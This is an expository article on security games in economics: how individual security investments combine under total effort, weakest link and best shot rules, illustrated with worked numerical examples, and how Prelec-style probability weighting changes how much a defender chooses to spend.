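# Probability weighting in security games: total effort, weakest link and best shot

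## How individual efforts combine into shared security

A security game is a mathematical model in which several people each decide how much to spend on protection, and each person's safety also depends on what the others spend. These models come from game theory, the study of choices whose results depend on other people's choices. Economists have used them to study flood walls and military alliances, and computer scientists have used them to study networks, where one careless user can expose everyone else.

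The models differ mainly in how they combine separate efforts into one level of security. Security depends on the average effort under the total effort rule, only on the lowest effort under weakest link, and only on the highest under best shot.

In all of these games, each player chooses a security investment, *s*, between 0 (no protection) and 1 (full protection), and full protection costs *b*. Each player loses *L* if an attack succeeds. The attack probability, *x*, is the true probability that an attack succeeds, given everyone's investments.

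### Two households and one front door

Suppose two households share the front door of a small building. A burglary would cost each household £100 and is certain if neither spends anything on security. Either household can spend £60 on better locks and lighting, and each contribution removes half of the original risk. The table shows each household's expected loss, including its payment, with household A's figure first.

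| | B pays | B does not pay |
|---|---|---|
| **A pays** | £60, £60 | £110, £50 |
| **A does not pay** | £50, £110 | £100, £100 |

If B pays, A loses £60 by paying and £50 by not paying. If B does not pay, A loses £110 by paying and £100 by not paying. Either way, A is £10 better off not paying, and the same is true for B. So neither pays, and each expects to lose £100, although each would lose only £60 if both paid. A's £60 payment would reduce their combined expected losses by £100, but half of that benefit would go to B, and A has no reason to count it.

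The two refusals form a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices from which no player gains by changing only their own choice. The definition considers one player's change at a time, so an equilibrium can be bad for everyone in it. Both households would be better off if both paid, but that is not an equilibrium because each could save £10 by dropping out alone.

Economists call a benefit like the safety of this door a public good, because both households enjoy it whether or not they paid, and one household's enjoyment leaves no less for the other. Public goods invite free riding, which here means spending less because other players' spending already protects you. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Free Rider Problem*, the temptation arises when a member's benefit depends mainly on what others contribute, the member's own contribution probably costs more than it brings back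 to that member, and one person's decision has little effect on whether others contribute. At the front door, a contribution costs its giver only £10 more than it brings back. If a burglary cost each household £150, a £60 contribution would save its giver £75, and both households would pay. Whether people free ride therefore depends on the costs and savings, and also on how the contributions combine.

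### Hirshleifer's dykes and Varian's walls

At the front door, the contributions add up. Economists had long assumed that all public goods work this way, until Jack Hirshleifer of the University of California, Los Angeles, set out the alternatives in a 1983 article. His categories also apply outside security. *Asteroid Defense and Types of Public Goods* (Econ Focus, 2015) uses cutting greenhouse gas emissions as its example of total effort, since one country's cuts achieve little if the others go on polluting. Its example of best shot is intercepting an asteroid, where one success protects the whole planet and further attempts add nothing.

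*The attack and defense of weakest-link networks* (Kovenock, Roberson and Sheremeta, 2018) traces the term "weakest link" to Hirshleifer's story of Anarchia, a circular, low-lying island prone to flooding. Each inhabitant owns a slice of land running down to the shore and decides how high a dyke to build along that stretch. Once the sea tops the lowest dyke, the whole island floods. *Flooding and the weak link game* (2012), a blog post, considers an Anarchia with four owners, one of them called Andy. If Andy expects the other three to build high, he does best to build high too, because a low dyke would leave the only gap. If he expects even one of them to build low, building high would waste his money. Everyone building high and everyone building low are therefore both Nash equilibria, and nobody can free ride on a neighbour's higher dyke.

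The island is an imperfect example of the weakest-link rule. Brooks points out in *Weak Links in the Theory of Weakest-Link Public Goods* that a cautious owner could build a dyke around his whole plot, including the inland sides. He would need a longer dyke, but he would stay dry whatever his neighbours did, even if the lowest dyke on the island failed. This objection is right about Anarchia, but it limits the weakest-link rule rather than refuting it. The rule still fits where players cannot wall themselves off from each other, or where doing so costs too much. Real cases can also depart from the rule because one player's carelessness does not affect everyone equally. In the blog post's example of a stream that landowners must keep clear of debris, a blockage floods only the people upstream of it. In their basic form, all three rules leave out such differences and give every player the same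 attack probability.

In *System Reliability and Free Riding*, the economist Hal Varian applied the classification to computer systems, whose reliability depends on teams of programmers and administrators. He illustrated it with city walls. If a city has one wall whose strength depends on the combined work of all its builders, the rule is total effort. If the wall's height varies and the enemy comes over at the lowest point, the rule is weakest link. If the city has several walls and only the highest one matters, the rule is best shot. Varian added that many real systems mix these cases.

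### The three rules as attack probabilities

Varian worked with two players and left open the exact curve that leads from combined effort to reliability. Grossklags, Christin and Chuang, in *Secure or Insure?*, extended the games to any number of players, *N*, and made the relation a straight line. Their model also lets players buy insurance, such as backups, which reduces the size of a loss and leaves its probability alone. Without insurance, and with an attack certain to be attempted, their three games come down to three formulas for the attack probability:

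Total effort: *x* = 1 − (*s*₁ + *s*₂ + … + *s*ₙ) / *N*

Weakest link: *x* = 1 − min(*s*₁, *s*₂, …, *s*ₙ)

Best shot: *x* = 1 − max(*s*₁, *s*₂, …, *s*ₙ)

If attacks happen only some of the time, the right-hand side is multiplied by the probability of an attempt, so a one-in-two chance of an attempt halves every attack probability. A player who invests *s* expects to lose *Lx* from attacks and pays *bs* for protection, and chooses *s* to minimise the total. The front door example was a total effort game with *N* = 2, *b* = £60 and *L* = £100.

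If four players invest 0.2, 0.5, 0.8 and 0.9, their average investment is 0.6, so under total effort an attack succeeds with probability 0.4. Under weakest link only the lowest investment, 0.2, counts, and the probability is 0.8. Under best shot only the highest, 0.9, counts, and the probability is 0.1. With the same investments, an attack is therefore eight times as likely to succeed under weakest link as under best shot. The table also shows what happens when one player invests a further 0.1.

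| Who invests 0.1 more | Total effort | Weakest link | Best shot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 0.400 | 0.800 | 0.100 |
| The player at 0.2 | 0.375 | 0.700 | 0.100 |
| The player at 0.5 | 0.375 | 0.800 | 0.100 |
| The player at 0.9 | 0.375 | 0.800 | 0.000 |

Under total effort, extra investment lowers the risk by the same amount whoever makes it. In a group of four, each extra 0.1 lowers the risk by 0.025, a quarter of what it would achieve for a player defending alone. This share shrinks as the group grows. In a group of 1,000, a player who goes from no protection to full protection lowers everyone's risk by 0.001. Under the other two rules, one player has the full influence of a lone defender and the rest have none. That player is the lowest investor under weakest link and the highest under best shot. But if two players tie for the lowest investment, neither can improve a weakest-link defence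 alone, and if two tie for the highest, either could spend less without weakening a best-shot defence. The equilibria of the three games depend on these differences in influence.

Computer security has examples of total effort, weakest link and best shot. In a peer-to-peer service such as BitTorrent, a user downloads pieces of a file from many other users' machines at once. The speed of the transfer depends on what all those machines supply together, so an attacker who wants to slow it down faces their total effort. Breaking into an organisation is usually a weakest-link problem, because one weak password or infected computer can let an intruder through the perimeter, and from there the intruder can often reach the rest. For best shot, Grossklags and colleagues point to systems with built-in redundancy. An attacker who wants to cut communication between two well-connected points on the internet's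 backbone has to shut down every route between them, because traffic can still get through if one route survives.

Peer-to-peer networks can fall under either the total effort or the best shot rule, depending on the attacker's aim. Total effort applies when an attacker wants to slow a file's distribution, which requires wearing down the machines in aggregate. If the aim is to erase the file, the rule is best shot, because a single unharmed machine keeps the file available and the attacker has to reach every copy. Choosing the rule therefore requires knowing what counts as a successful attack as well as how the network is laid out.

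### Defenders' efforts and attackers' efforts

The three rules describe how defenders' efforts combine. In the original games, the attacker makes no choices. In the model of Grossklags and colleagues, attacks arrive from outside with a fixed probability, much as storms arrive on Anarchia. Varian introduces an adversary only in a short section at the end, where the chance of failure depends on the defender's effort minus the attacker's. Even in a game with an adversary, "weakest link" refers only to the defenders' investments. An attacker has to overcome the lowest of them, but the rule does not specify how several attackers' efforts would add up.

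Attackers' efforts also combine, and the rule they follow depends on how the defence is built. If a defence holds only when all its parts hold, the attackers need to break only one part. Chowdhury and Topolyan (2016), in *The Attack-and-Defense Group Contests*, model this as a contest between two teams, with weakest link for the defenders and best shot for the attackers. One of their examples is software, where a virus that captures one component can infect the whole system, so the defenders need every component to hold while the virus writers need only one virus to get in. If the defence is instead redundant and survives as long as one route does, the defenders follow best shot and the attackers, who must succeed everywhere, follow weakest link.

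Each side's role in this pairing depends on the task it faces, and the everyday labels of attacker and defender can mislead. When intelligence agencies hunt for a terrorist network, Chowdhury and Topolyan treat the agencies as the best-shot side, because one agency that uncovers one plot can expose the whole organisation, while the terrorists have to keep every plot hidden. When the same terrorists try to strike a country, they become the best-shot side, because any successful strike serves their purpose and the agencies have to stop them all. A price-fixing cartel is in the same position as the hidden network, because its firms are only as safe as the least careful of them and a single country's competition authority can find them out.

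"Weakest link" also has two meanings, and confusing them can produce wrong numbers. In the formula above, four players who each invest 0.9 face an attack probability of 0.1, because a single attack meets a shared defense as strong as the lowest investment. Kovenock and colleagues instead use the term for a set of separately contested targets, where the defender wins only by holding all of them. If an attacker tries all four and each holds with probability 0.9, independently of the rest, the defender keeps all four with probability 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9, or about 0.66. The chance of a breach is then about 0.34, more than three times the figure from the formula. *Move Over, Prisoner's Dilemma* (2026) defines winning as Kovenock and colleagues do, with the defender's payoff equal to the probability that every target holds and the attacker's equal to the probability that at least one falls. In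 both usages one failure is enough to defeat the defense, but adding places to attack raises the risk by itself only when the targets are separate.

### When players misjudge the risk

Every calculation so far has assumed that players take the attack probability at its true value, so the households at the front door treated a 50 per cent risk of losing £100 as a cost of £50. But behavioural economists and psychologists have found that people tend to give small probabilities too much weight and large ones too little. *Behavioral and Game-Theoretic Security Investments in Interdependent Systems Modeled by Attack Graphs* (2020) builds this pattern into a model of security spending.

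The error matters because investment decisions depend on changes in risk. To someone who takes probabilities at their true value, cutting the chance of a £100 burglary from 55 to 50 per cent is worth £5, and so is cutting it from 5 per cent to zero. A person who exaggerates small risks will see the second cut as much larger, and may pay for it while refusing the first. In a security game, the risk a player starts from depends on what everyone else has spent and on the rule that combines the spending, so one player's misjudgement can change what is worth doing for another. Hota and Sundaram, in *Interdependent Security Games under Behavioral Probability Weighting*, found that the Nash equilibria have a much richer structure when players weight probabilities in this way. For each of the three rules, the question is how misjudging the probability of attack changes the level of protection, and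 whether it leaves the players safer or more exposed.

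## What the three games predict when risk is judged correctly

Unweighted players, who judge risk correctly, are the baseline for measuring the effects of misjudged risk. Grossklags and colleagues derived the equilibria for *N* identical unweighted players, and Hota and Sundaram restated them for games without insurance. The results depend mainly on the cost ratio, *b/L*. In the examples below, full investment costs a player £30 and a successful attack costs £100, so the cost ratio is 0.3.

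### Total effort: three players invest, five do not

Under total effort, full investment saves a player *L/N* in expected losses, whatever the others do, and costs her *b*. Because the formula is a straight line, every part of her investment brings the same return, so if any investment pays, full investment pays best. She invests 1 if *L/N* is greater than *b* and 0 if it is smaller. Put in terms of the cost ratio, everyone invests fully if *Nb/L* is below 1, and nobody invests if it is above 1. (At exactly 1 the players are indifferent, and any set of investments is an equilibrium.)

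In a group of three, each player's investment saves her £33.33 and costs £30, so all three invest and no attack succeeds. With a fourth player, the saving falls to £25. Nobody invests, an attack is certain to succeed, and each player loses £100, even though the threat and the price of protection are unchanged. The same happens in a group of five, where the saving is only £20.

Economists measure the waste by comparing the players' choices with those of a hypothetical planner, who sets everyone's investment to minimise the group's combined cost and so counts what each player's investment saves the others. In a group of any size, £30 from one player lowers the group's combined expected losses by £100, so the planner would have the groups of three and five both invest. The group of five would then pay £150 in total instead of losing £500. In general, the planner invests whenever *b* is below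 *L*, while the players invest only when *b* is below *L/N*. The gap between these thresholds widens with every new member.

### Weakest link: any common level will do

As on Anarchia, a player does best to match the lowest investment among the others. If that is 0.4, investing more leaves the attack probability at 0.6, while each 0.1 she cuts from her investment below 0.4 saves her £3 but adds £10 to her expected losses. The same holds at every other level, so all players invest the same amount in equilibrium, and any common investment from 0 to 1 is an equilibrium as long as *b* is below *L*. If *b* is above *L*, even matching the others costs more than it saves, so everyone invests nothing.

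In the equilibrium where everyone invests *s*, each player expects to lose £100 − £70*s* in all, which falls from £100 when nobody invests to £30 when everyone invests fully. The players would therefore choose the fully secure equilibrium if they could choose together, and so would the planner.

It is less clear whether they would reach it. Varian thinks it natural to expect the equilibrium that everyone prefers. He also shows that if the players move in turn and can see earlier moves, that equilibrium is the only one left, because the first player knows that the second will match her effort.

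Grossklags and colleagues are more doubtful about large groups whose members move at the same time. Suppose each player has a 1 per cent chance of investing nothing and is otherwise expected to invest fully. The chance that at least one player invests nothing is about 5 per cent in a group of five and 63 per cent in a group of 100. A player should invest fully only if the chance that all the others do so is greater than the cost ratio of 0.3, which is true in a group of 120 but not in a group of 121. The equilibrium condition itself does not depend on group size, but group size matters a great deal once players have any doubt about each other.

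### Best shot: one player pays

Under best shot, each 0.1 a player invests above the others' highest investment saves her £10 and costs £3, so if she invests more than the others, she does best to invest 1. She therefore chooses between paying £30 and relying on the others' highest investment. She does best to invest nothing if someone else invests 1, and to invest 1 if nobody else invests. With *b* below *L*, there is an equilibrium in which one player, who can be any of them, invests 1 and the rest invest 0. With *b* above *L*, nobody invests.

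Grossklags and colleagues nevertheless conclude that the game has no protection equilibrium. They describe players who keep switching between full investment and free riding, since everyone wants to invest when nobody does and everyone wants to stop once they all have. Their conclusion is correct for players who always act alike, but it overlooks the equilibria in which identical players make different choices, which Hota and Sundaram include.

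If the players have no way of settling who pays, however, each may invest at random. In such an equilibrium, each player must be indifferent between paying £30 and risking £100, so the chance that nobody else invests must be 30 per cent. With two players, each invests with probability 0.7, and an attack succeeds 9 per cent of the time. With five, each invests with probability of about 0.26, and an attack succeeds 22 per cent of the time. Barbieri and Malueg (2014), in *Group efforts when performance is determined by the "best shot"*, similarly found in a more general model that as more players take an active part, each tends to do less and the highest effort tends to fall.

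The table gives the outcomes for five players, with *L* = £100 and *b* = £30.

| Rule | Investments in equilibrium | Attack probability | Combined expected cost | Planner's combined cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total effort | Nobody invests | 1 | £500 | £150 |
| Weakest link | Any common level | 0 to 1 | £150 to £500 | £150 |
| Best shot, one payer | One invests 1, four invest 0 | 0 | £30 | £30 |
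| Best shot, at random | Each invests 1 with probability 0.26 | 0.22 | £150 | £30 |

Best shot has its own free-riding problem when protection is expensive. If full investment cost £150, no player would pay it to avoid a £100 loss, even though one player's payment would save the five of them £500 in total.

### Varian's version: diminishing returns

The all-or-nothing result under total effort depends on the probability of success being linear in effort. Varian instead assumes that it is concave, so each additional unit of effort raises it by less. His players can also differ in how much they value a working system and in what effort costs them. The relevant quantity for each player is the benefit-cost ratio, the value of the system divided by the cost of a unit of effort.

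A simple curve illustrates his results. Let the system hold with probability *E*/(1 + *E*), where *E* is the effort that counts under the rule and has no upper limit. One unit gives a probability of one half, two units give two thirds, and three units give three quarters. Suppose effort costs £10 a unit, and Ann values a working system at £90 and Bob at £40, so their benefit-cost ratios are 9 and 4. The slope of the curve is 1/(1 + *E*)², and a player stops adding effort when that slope times the player's value falls to £10. Ann therefore wants *E* to reach 2, and Bob wants it to reach 1.

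Under total effort, Ann supplies both units and Bob supplies none. If Bob did supply one, Ann would raise the total to 2, and Bob could then withdraw his unit and still have all the security he wanted. The system holds with probability two thirds, which is neither of the extremes in the straight-line game. Under weakest link, Bob will not supply more than 1 unit and Ann has no reason to supply more than Bob, so the system holds with probability one half at best. Reliability depends on the player with the highest ratio under total effort and on the player with the lowest ratio under weakest link.

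In the total effort game, the wrong player may also end up doing the work, since a planner would give it to whoever can do it most cheaply. If Bob valued the system at £20 but could supply effort at £5 a unit, his ratio of value to cost would still be 4, and Ann would still do everything at twice his cost per unit.

### Can the less interested player carry a best-shot defence?

Varian treats best shot as equivalent to total effort and calls it obvious that only the player with the highest benefit-cost ratio will contribute. This is one equilibrium, since Bob has no reason to contribute if Ann supplies 2 units, but there may be others.

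Suppose Bob supplies 1 unit and Ann supplies nothing. Bob's unit is worth £20 to him and costs £10, so he has no reason to withdraw or change it. Ann has an even chance of a working system worth £90 to her, so she expects £45 without spending anything. Under total effort, she would add a second unit, which would cost £10 and raise her expected benefit by £15. Under best shot, a single unit from her would add nothing to Bob's. She would have to supply two units herself, at a cost of £20, to raise the probability to two thirds. She would then expect £60 − £20 = £40, which is £5 less than if she left the job to Bob. Bob is the sole contributor in this equilibrium, although his benefit-cost ratio is less than half of hers.

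So the claim holds only if the players' ratios are far enough apart. With this curve, Ann would step in if she valued the system at more than about £117. Chowdhury, Lee and Sheremeta (2013), in *Top guns may not fire*, reach a similar conclusion for contests between groups in which each group's best effort counts. At most one member of each group is active in any equilibrium. The member who values the prize most can free ride on one who values it less, but only if, as in the example, the gap between their values is not too large.

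### Group size, fines and the order of moves

Varian's model differs from the straight-line game on the effect of group size. Suppose every player values the system at £144, and the first has an effort cost of £9 a unit. Alone, she gives the system a 75 per cent chance of holding. Now two more players join, with costs of £4 and £16. Under total effort, the £4 player does all the work and the chance rises to 83 per cent. Under weakest link, the £16 player's effort limits the system, and the chance falls to 67 per cent at best. A larger group is more likely to include both someone very good at the task and someone very bad at it, so Varian concludes that systems become more reliable with size under total effort and less reliable under weakest link.

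The two models disagree about total effort because Varian adds the efforts up and Grossklags and colleagues average them. When efforts are added, a unit of work benefits its supplier as much in a group of 50 as in a group of two, but when they are averaged, the benefit shrinks as the group grows. Adding fits a city wall of fixed length, since each new resident is another possible builder, while averaging is closer if every new resident also adds a stretch of wall to be built. Even in Varian's model, free riding gets worse with size. If identical players each value the system at £40 and effort costs £10 a unit, they supply one unit in total however many of them there are, while a planner for four such players would want three.

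He also asks how the law could correct the shortfall. Under total effort, the remedy is a fine, equal to the others' losses, on the player who can prevent failure most cheaply. If Ann has to pay £40 whenever the system fails, she acts as though its success were worth £130 to her. She then supplies about 2.6 units, the amount a planner would choose, and the chance of success rises from 67 to 72 per cent.

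A court could give the £40 to Bob as compensation. Bob would then lose nothing from a failure and would have no reason to make an effort. This does no harm under total effort, because Ann is doing the work anyway, but under weakest link the system needs Bob's effort as much as Ann's. Varian therefore recommends a negligence rule for weakest link, in which the court sets a standard of care and a player pays for the other's losses only if she falls short of it. If the court sets the standard at the effort level the planner would choose, it is an equilibrium for both players to meet it. Equilibria with less effort remain, but the players can use the standard to know which one to aim for.

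The order of moves also matters. If Ann moves first under total effort, she can supply nothing and leave Bob to supply his one unit, which gives her £45, or supply two units herself, which gives her £40. She supplies nothing, so the chance of success falls from two thirds to one half. If Bob moves first, he supplies nothing and Ann supplies her two units as before. Varian advises anyone who wants the most secure outcome to let the player with the lower ratio move first.

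### Insurance as an alternative to protection

In the model of Grossklags and colleagues, players can also buy self-insurance, such as backups, which helps only the buyer. Full self-insurance costs *c* and removes the whole loss.

In the straight-line total effort game with three players, everyone invested £30 in protection. If insurance is also available for £50, a player still protects when the other two do, because £30 is less than £50. If the other two insure, protecting alone would cost her £30 and leave her with a two-thirds chance of losing £100, an expected total of £96.67, so she insures too. Both outcomes are equilibria, but insuring costs everyone £20 more. Grossklags, Christin and Chuang (2008), in *Security investment (failures) in five economic environments*, prove that a player's choice here depends on how much protection she expects from the others. In this example, protection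 is the only equilibrium if insurance costs more than £96.67. With five players, insurance at £50 is an improvement, since they would not have protected themselves and now pay £50 each instead of losing £100.

Insurance also removes the poorer equilibria under weakest link. At a common protection level of about 0.71, protection and the remaining risk together cost £50. If insurance also costs £50, every player prefers it to any lower common level, so either the group protects itself at that level or above, or everyone insures.

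Under best shot, cheap insurance can be wasteful. If insurance costs each player £20, nobody will pay £30 to protect the group, so five players spend £100 on insurance when one of them could have protected them all for £30.

### The weakest target game

In all these games a successful attack harms everyone. Grossklags and colleagues added a game in which the attacker compromises only the player with the lowest protection, or all those tied for lowest. The game is meant to represent attackers such as spammers, who need many computers and take whichever are easiest to capture. In the basic version the attack always succeeds, no matter how well protected the target is.

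This game has no equilibrium in which players choose fixed amounts. Johnson, Grossklags and colleagues prove this case by case in *Nash Equilibria for Weakest Target Security Games with Heterogeneous Agents*. If nobody invests, any one player can avoid the attack by spending a tiny amount. If all invest the same positive amount, all are targets, and any one of them would do better to spend nothing, since the attacker will strike her either way. If the amounts differ, a player above the lowest can spend less and still stay above it.

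In any equilibrium, players choose their protection at random, and Johnson and colleagues give the exact probabilities for identical players. With five players, the usual £100 loss and £30 cost, and no insurance, each player chooses full protection about 91 per cent of the time and some lower amount otherwise. In about 64 per cent of cases all five protect themselves fully, tie for lowest, and are all attacked. Each player's expected cost is £100, the same as she would lose if she spent nothing and the attacker always struck her. When players' costs and losses differ, there may be no equilibrium, even with random choices.

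A planner would spend almost nothing on protection. She would leave one player unprotected and have the other four invest just enough to stay above that player, at a combined cost of little more than £100 instead of £500. Grossklags and colleagues also consider a version in which full protection does stop the attack. In that version, it is an equilibrium for all five to protect themselves, at a combined cost of £150, but the planner still prefers to sacrifice one. The sacrifice need not be a person. A network's owner can set up a honeypot, a decoy computer designed to attract attackers, and lose very little when they break into it.

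## Probability weighting and the choice of a single defender

Players who do not weight probabilities treat a 30 per cent risk as exactly 30 per cent. Expected utility theory, the standard account of choice under risk for much of the twentieth century, also assumes that people take probabilities at face value. It does let them value money in their own way, so that a second £100 can matter less to someone than the first. In 1953 the French economist Maurice Allais published choices that broke the rule about probabilities. *Prospect Theory* (1979), by the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky, set out an alternative theory to explain such choices.

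### The choices that revealed the pattern

*The Probability Weighting Function* (Prelec, 1998) gives a simple version of Allais's discovery. Someone who prefers a sure $100,000 to a coin toss for $300,000 may also prefer a one-in-a-million ticket for $300,000 to a two-in-a-million ticket for $100,000. Each preference looks sensible, but expected utility theory does not allow both. The second pair of options is the first pair with both chances divided by 500,000, and dividing both expected utilities by the same number cannot change which is larger. Kahneman and Tversky's explanation was that people multiply the value of an outcome by a decision weight, *w*(*x*), instead of by its probability, *x*. Going from an even chance to certainty adds a great deal of weight, while going from one in a million to two in a million adds almost none.

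Professionals show the pattern too. In *Advances in Prospect Theory*, Tversky and Kahneman (1992) offered 156 money managers a choice between a sure $25,000 and a bet on the next day's change in the Dow Jones share index. The bet paid $75,000 if the index rose by more than 35 points, nothing if it rose by 30 to 35, and $25,000 otherwise. The sure money was chosen by 68 per cent. A second choice was the same except that both options paid nothing if the index rose by less than 30 points, and 77 per cent chose the option that could pay $75,000. The change removed the same $25,000 payment from both options, so it should not have affected anyone's preference, yet 53 per cent of the managers chose the sure money first and the $75,000 bet second. A small chance of ending up with nothing put them off when the alternative was certain, but mattered much less when both options were risky.

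Tversky and Kahneman traced the whole curve with 25 graduate students, who each attended three one-hour sessions. A computer showed a gamble beside seven sure amounts, and the student chose between the gamble and each amount. A second, finer list narrowed down the amount at which the student switched. The table gives the median results for a chance of losing $100.

| Chance of losing $100 | 5% | 25% | 50% | 75% | 95% |
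|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sure loss judged equally bad | $8 | $23.50 | $42 | $63 | $84 |

Someone who did not weight probabilities would pay $1 for each percentage point of risk removed. The students valued a cut from 5 per cent to zero at $8, or $1.60 a point, and a cut from certain loss to a 95 per cent chance of loss at $16, or $3.20 a point. They valued a cut from 50 to 25 per cent at only 74 cents a point. A defender who weighted probabilities this way would pay more per point to reduce risk near either end of the scale than in the middle.

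The students' attitudes to risk followed from this. They made the cautious choice 80 per cent of the time when the chance of a loss was small (10 per cent or less), as people do when they buy insurance, but gambled 87 per cent of the time when it was large (50 per cent or more). With gains they did the reverse, gambling on long shots and choosing caution when the odds were good. Of the 25 students, 22 showed all four tendencies.

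### Prelec's curve

Several formulas fit these results. Tversky and Kahneman used one with a single parameter, and their median estimates were 0.61 for gains and 0.69 for losses, where 1 would mean no distortion. Richard Gonzalez and George Wu proposed a formula in 1999 with two parameters, one for how bent the curve is and one for how high it sits. Work on security games mostly uses Prelec's:

*w*(*x*) = exp(−(−ln *x*)^α)

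Here ln is the natural logarithm, exp is its inverse, and α, the Prelec parameter, lies between 0 and 1. For a 5 per cent risk and an α of 0.6, −ln 0.05 is 3.00, which raised to the power 0.6 is 1.93, and exp(−1.93) is 0.145. The person therefore treats a 5 per cent risk much as someone who does not weight probabilities would treat a 14.5 per cent risk. If α is 1, the logarithm and exponential cancel and *w*(*x*) = *x*.

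Prelec chose the formula partly for its fit, but he also derived it from an assumption about preferences, which he called compound invariance. Suppose a person is indifferent between a sure $10,000 and an even chance of $30,000, and also between an even chance of $10,000 and a one-in-six chance of $30,000. (Expected utility theory would require one in four.) Now suppose she has to win each gamble twice in a row, and that she finds some new sure sum as good as a one-in-four chance of $30,000. Under compound invariance, she will also be indifferent between a one-in-four chance of that new sum and a one-in-36 chance of $30,000. Together with some more technical conditions, compound invariance implies that the curve must follow Prelec's formula. The person in this example has an α of about 0.73.

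| True probability | α = 0.8 | α = 0.6 | α = 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.034 | 0.082 | 0.158 |
| 5% | 0.090 | 0.145 | 0.212 |
| 10% | 0.142 | 0.192 | 0.248 |
| 25% | 0.273 | 0.296 | 0.320 |
| 36.8% | 0.368 | 0.368 | 0.368 |
| 50% | 0.474 | 0.448 | 0.422 |
| 75% | 0.691 | 0.623 | 0.545 |
| 90% | 0.848 | 0.772 | 0.666 |
| 99% | 0.975 | 0.939 | 0.853 |

The three columns agree at 36.8 per cent, which is 1/*e*. The negative natural logarithm of 1/*e* is 1, and 1 raised to any power is 1, so everyone gives this probability its true weight. People give too much weight to lower probabilities and too little to higher ones. This crossing point is close to earlier estimates, which Prelec lists as 0.30 to 0.39, with an average of 0.35 across nine data sets.

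Those estimates depend on the curve each researcher chose to fit. Wu and Gonzalez avoided this in *Curvature of the Probability Weighting Function* (1996) by using "ladders" of paired choices, in which each pair differed from the next only by an outcome added to both options. People's preference for the safer option should be weakest where the weighting curve is flattest, however they value the money. Wu and Gonzalez concluded that the curve becomes flatter up to a probability of about 0.40 and steeper after that, which is close to Prelec's turning point.

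A defender pays for changes in risk, so she cares about the slope of the curve more than its height. The slope is

*w*′(*x*) = α (−ln *x*)^(α−1) *w*(*x*) / *x*

and it is U-shaped. It reaches its minimum at 1/*e*, where it equals α. With α at 0.6, cutting the risk by one point from 37 per cent feels like cutting it by 0.6 of a point. The slope is about 1.1 at a risk of 5 per cent, 1.3 at 90 per cent and 3.6 at 99 per cent, and it grows without limit towards both ends.

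Prelec drew his curve with a typical α of 0.65 and found it remarkably close to the published estimates. It matches Tversky and Kahneman's curve for losses well over most of the range. Both curves give an even chance a weight of 0.45, and a 10 per cent chance gets 0.18 on Prelec's and 0.17 on theirs. They differ more near the edges, where a 1 per cent chance gets 0.067 on Prelec's curve and 0.040 on theirs. Stott (2006), in *Cumulative Prospect Theory Functional Menagerie*, fitted 256 versions of cumulative prospect theory to experimental data, and the best one used Prelec's weights. The choice of formula may not matter much for the general results on security games. Hota and Sundaram (2015), in *Interdependent Security Games on Networks under Behavioral Probability Weighting*, show that the three best-known formulas all have a U-shaped slope at the parameter values found in experiments.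 The examples below use an α of 0.6.

### Putting the weights into a security game

A weighting player chooses her investment, *s*, to minimise

*L* *w*(*x*) + *bs*

where an unweighted player would minimise *Lx* + *bs*. Nothing else in the game changes. The payment carries no weight because she makes it whether or not an attack succeeds.

A defender who overweights a small risk can still know its true probability. If an expert tells her that the attack probability is 5 per cent, she can believe it and still be willing to pay up to £14.50 to remove a 5 per cent chance of losing £100. Weighting concerns how much a known probability counts in a decision, so it is compatible with equilibrium reasoning. The players in a Nash equilibrium can agree on what everyone invests and on the true attack probability that results, while each judges the gain from changing her investment by her own weighted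 costs. They need not have the same α. *Behavioral and Game-Theoretic Security Investments in Interdependent Systems Modeled by Attack Graphs* proves that such an equilibrium exists for defenders who weight the risks on each step of an attacker's route through a network.

Prospect theory also has a value function, which turns sums of money into felt gains and losses. In Tversky and Kahneman's estimates, a loss of *y* dollars counts in proportion to *y* to the power 0.88, and a loss weighs about 2.25 times as much as an equal gain. Hota and Sundaram leave the value function out because the size of the loss does not depend on anyone's investment. An attack either succeeds or fails, so the value function would only replace the fixed number *L* with another fixed number, and *L* can be read as the loss the player feels.

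This is right about *L*, but the payment *bs* does depend on the player's choice, and the argument counts it at its monetary value. Suppose full protection costs £180 and a burglary would cost £100. If a player weights the burglary loss by 2.25 but treats the locks as an ordinary purchase, she acts on a cost ratio of 180/225, or 0.8, instead of 1.8. If she also treats the payment as a loss, the 2.25 multiplies both sums and the ratio stays at 1.8. The value function therefore does not affect the form of the results below, but it can affect the cost ratio a household acts on.

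### How much one defender spends

With one player, the total effort, weakest link and best shot rules are the same, and the attack probability is 1 − *s*. A defender who does not weight probabilities buys full protection if the cost ratio, *b/L*, is below 1 and none if it is above 1. The table shows the choices of a defender with an α of 0.6 who faces a £100 loss and for whom full protection costs £90.

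| Investment | Attack probability | Weighted loss | Payment | Total as she weighs it | True expected total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0 | £100.00 | £0 | £100.00 | £100 |
| 0.1 | 0.9 | £77.20 | £9 | £86.20 | £99 |
| 0.2 | 0.8 | £66.60 | £18 | £84.60 | £98 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | £44.80 | £45 | £89.80 | £95 |
| 0.9 | 0.1 | £19.20 | £81 | £100.20 | £91 |
| 1 | 0.0 | £0 | £90 | £90.00 | £90 |

Her best choice is to invest about 0.2, which brings her spending and weighted loss to a total of £84.60. An unweighted defender would invest 1. The first £18 cuts her risk of loss from 100 to 80 per cent and her weighted loss by £33. Another £72 would remove the remaining risk but cut her weighted loss by only £67, so she doesn't spend it. An unweighted defender would value that reduction in risk at £80 and spend the £72.

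Leaving an attack probability of *x* saves the defender *bx* in payments and adds *L* *w*(*x*) in weighted losses. This is better than full protection if *w*(*x*)/*x* is less than *b/L*. So she invests fully as long as the cost ratio *b/L* is below the smallest value that *w*(*x*)/*x* can take.

Hota and Sundaram call the probability where this happens *z*. On a graph, a straight line from the origin to the point on the curve at *x* has a slope of *w*(*x*)/*x*, and this slope is smallest where the line just touches the curve from below. At that point the line and the curve have the same slope, so

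*w*′(*z*) = *w*(*z*) / *z*

Putting Prelec's slope into this equation gives α (−ln *z*)^(α−1) = 1, or −ln *z* = α^(1/(1−α)). When α is 0.6, −ln *z* is 0.6^2.5, or 0.279, so *z* is about 0.757. The weight of *z* is 0.628, so the threshold is 0.628/0.757, or 0.83.

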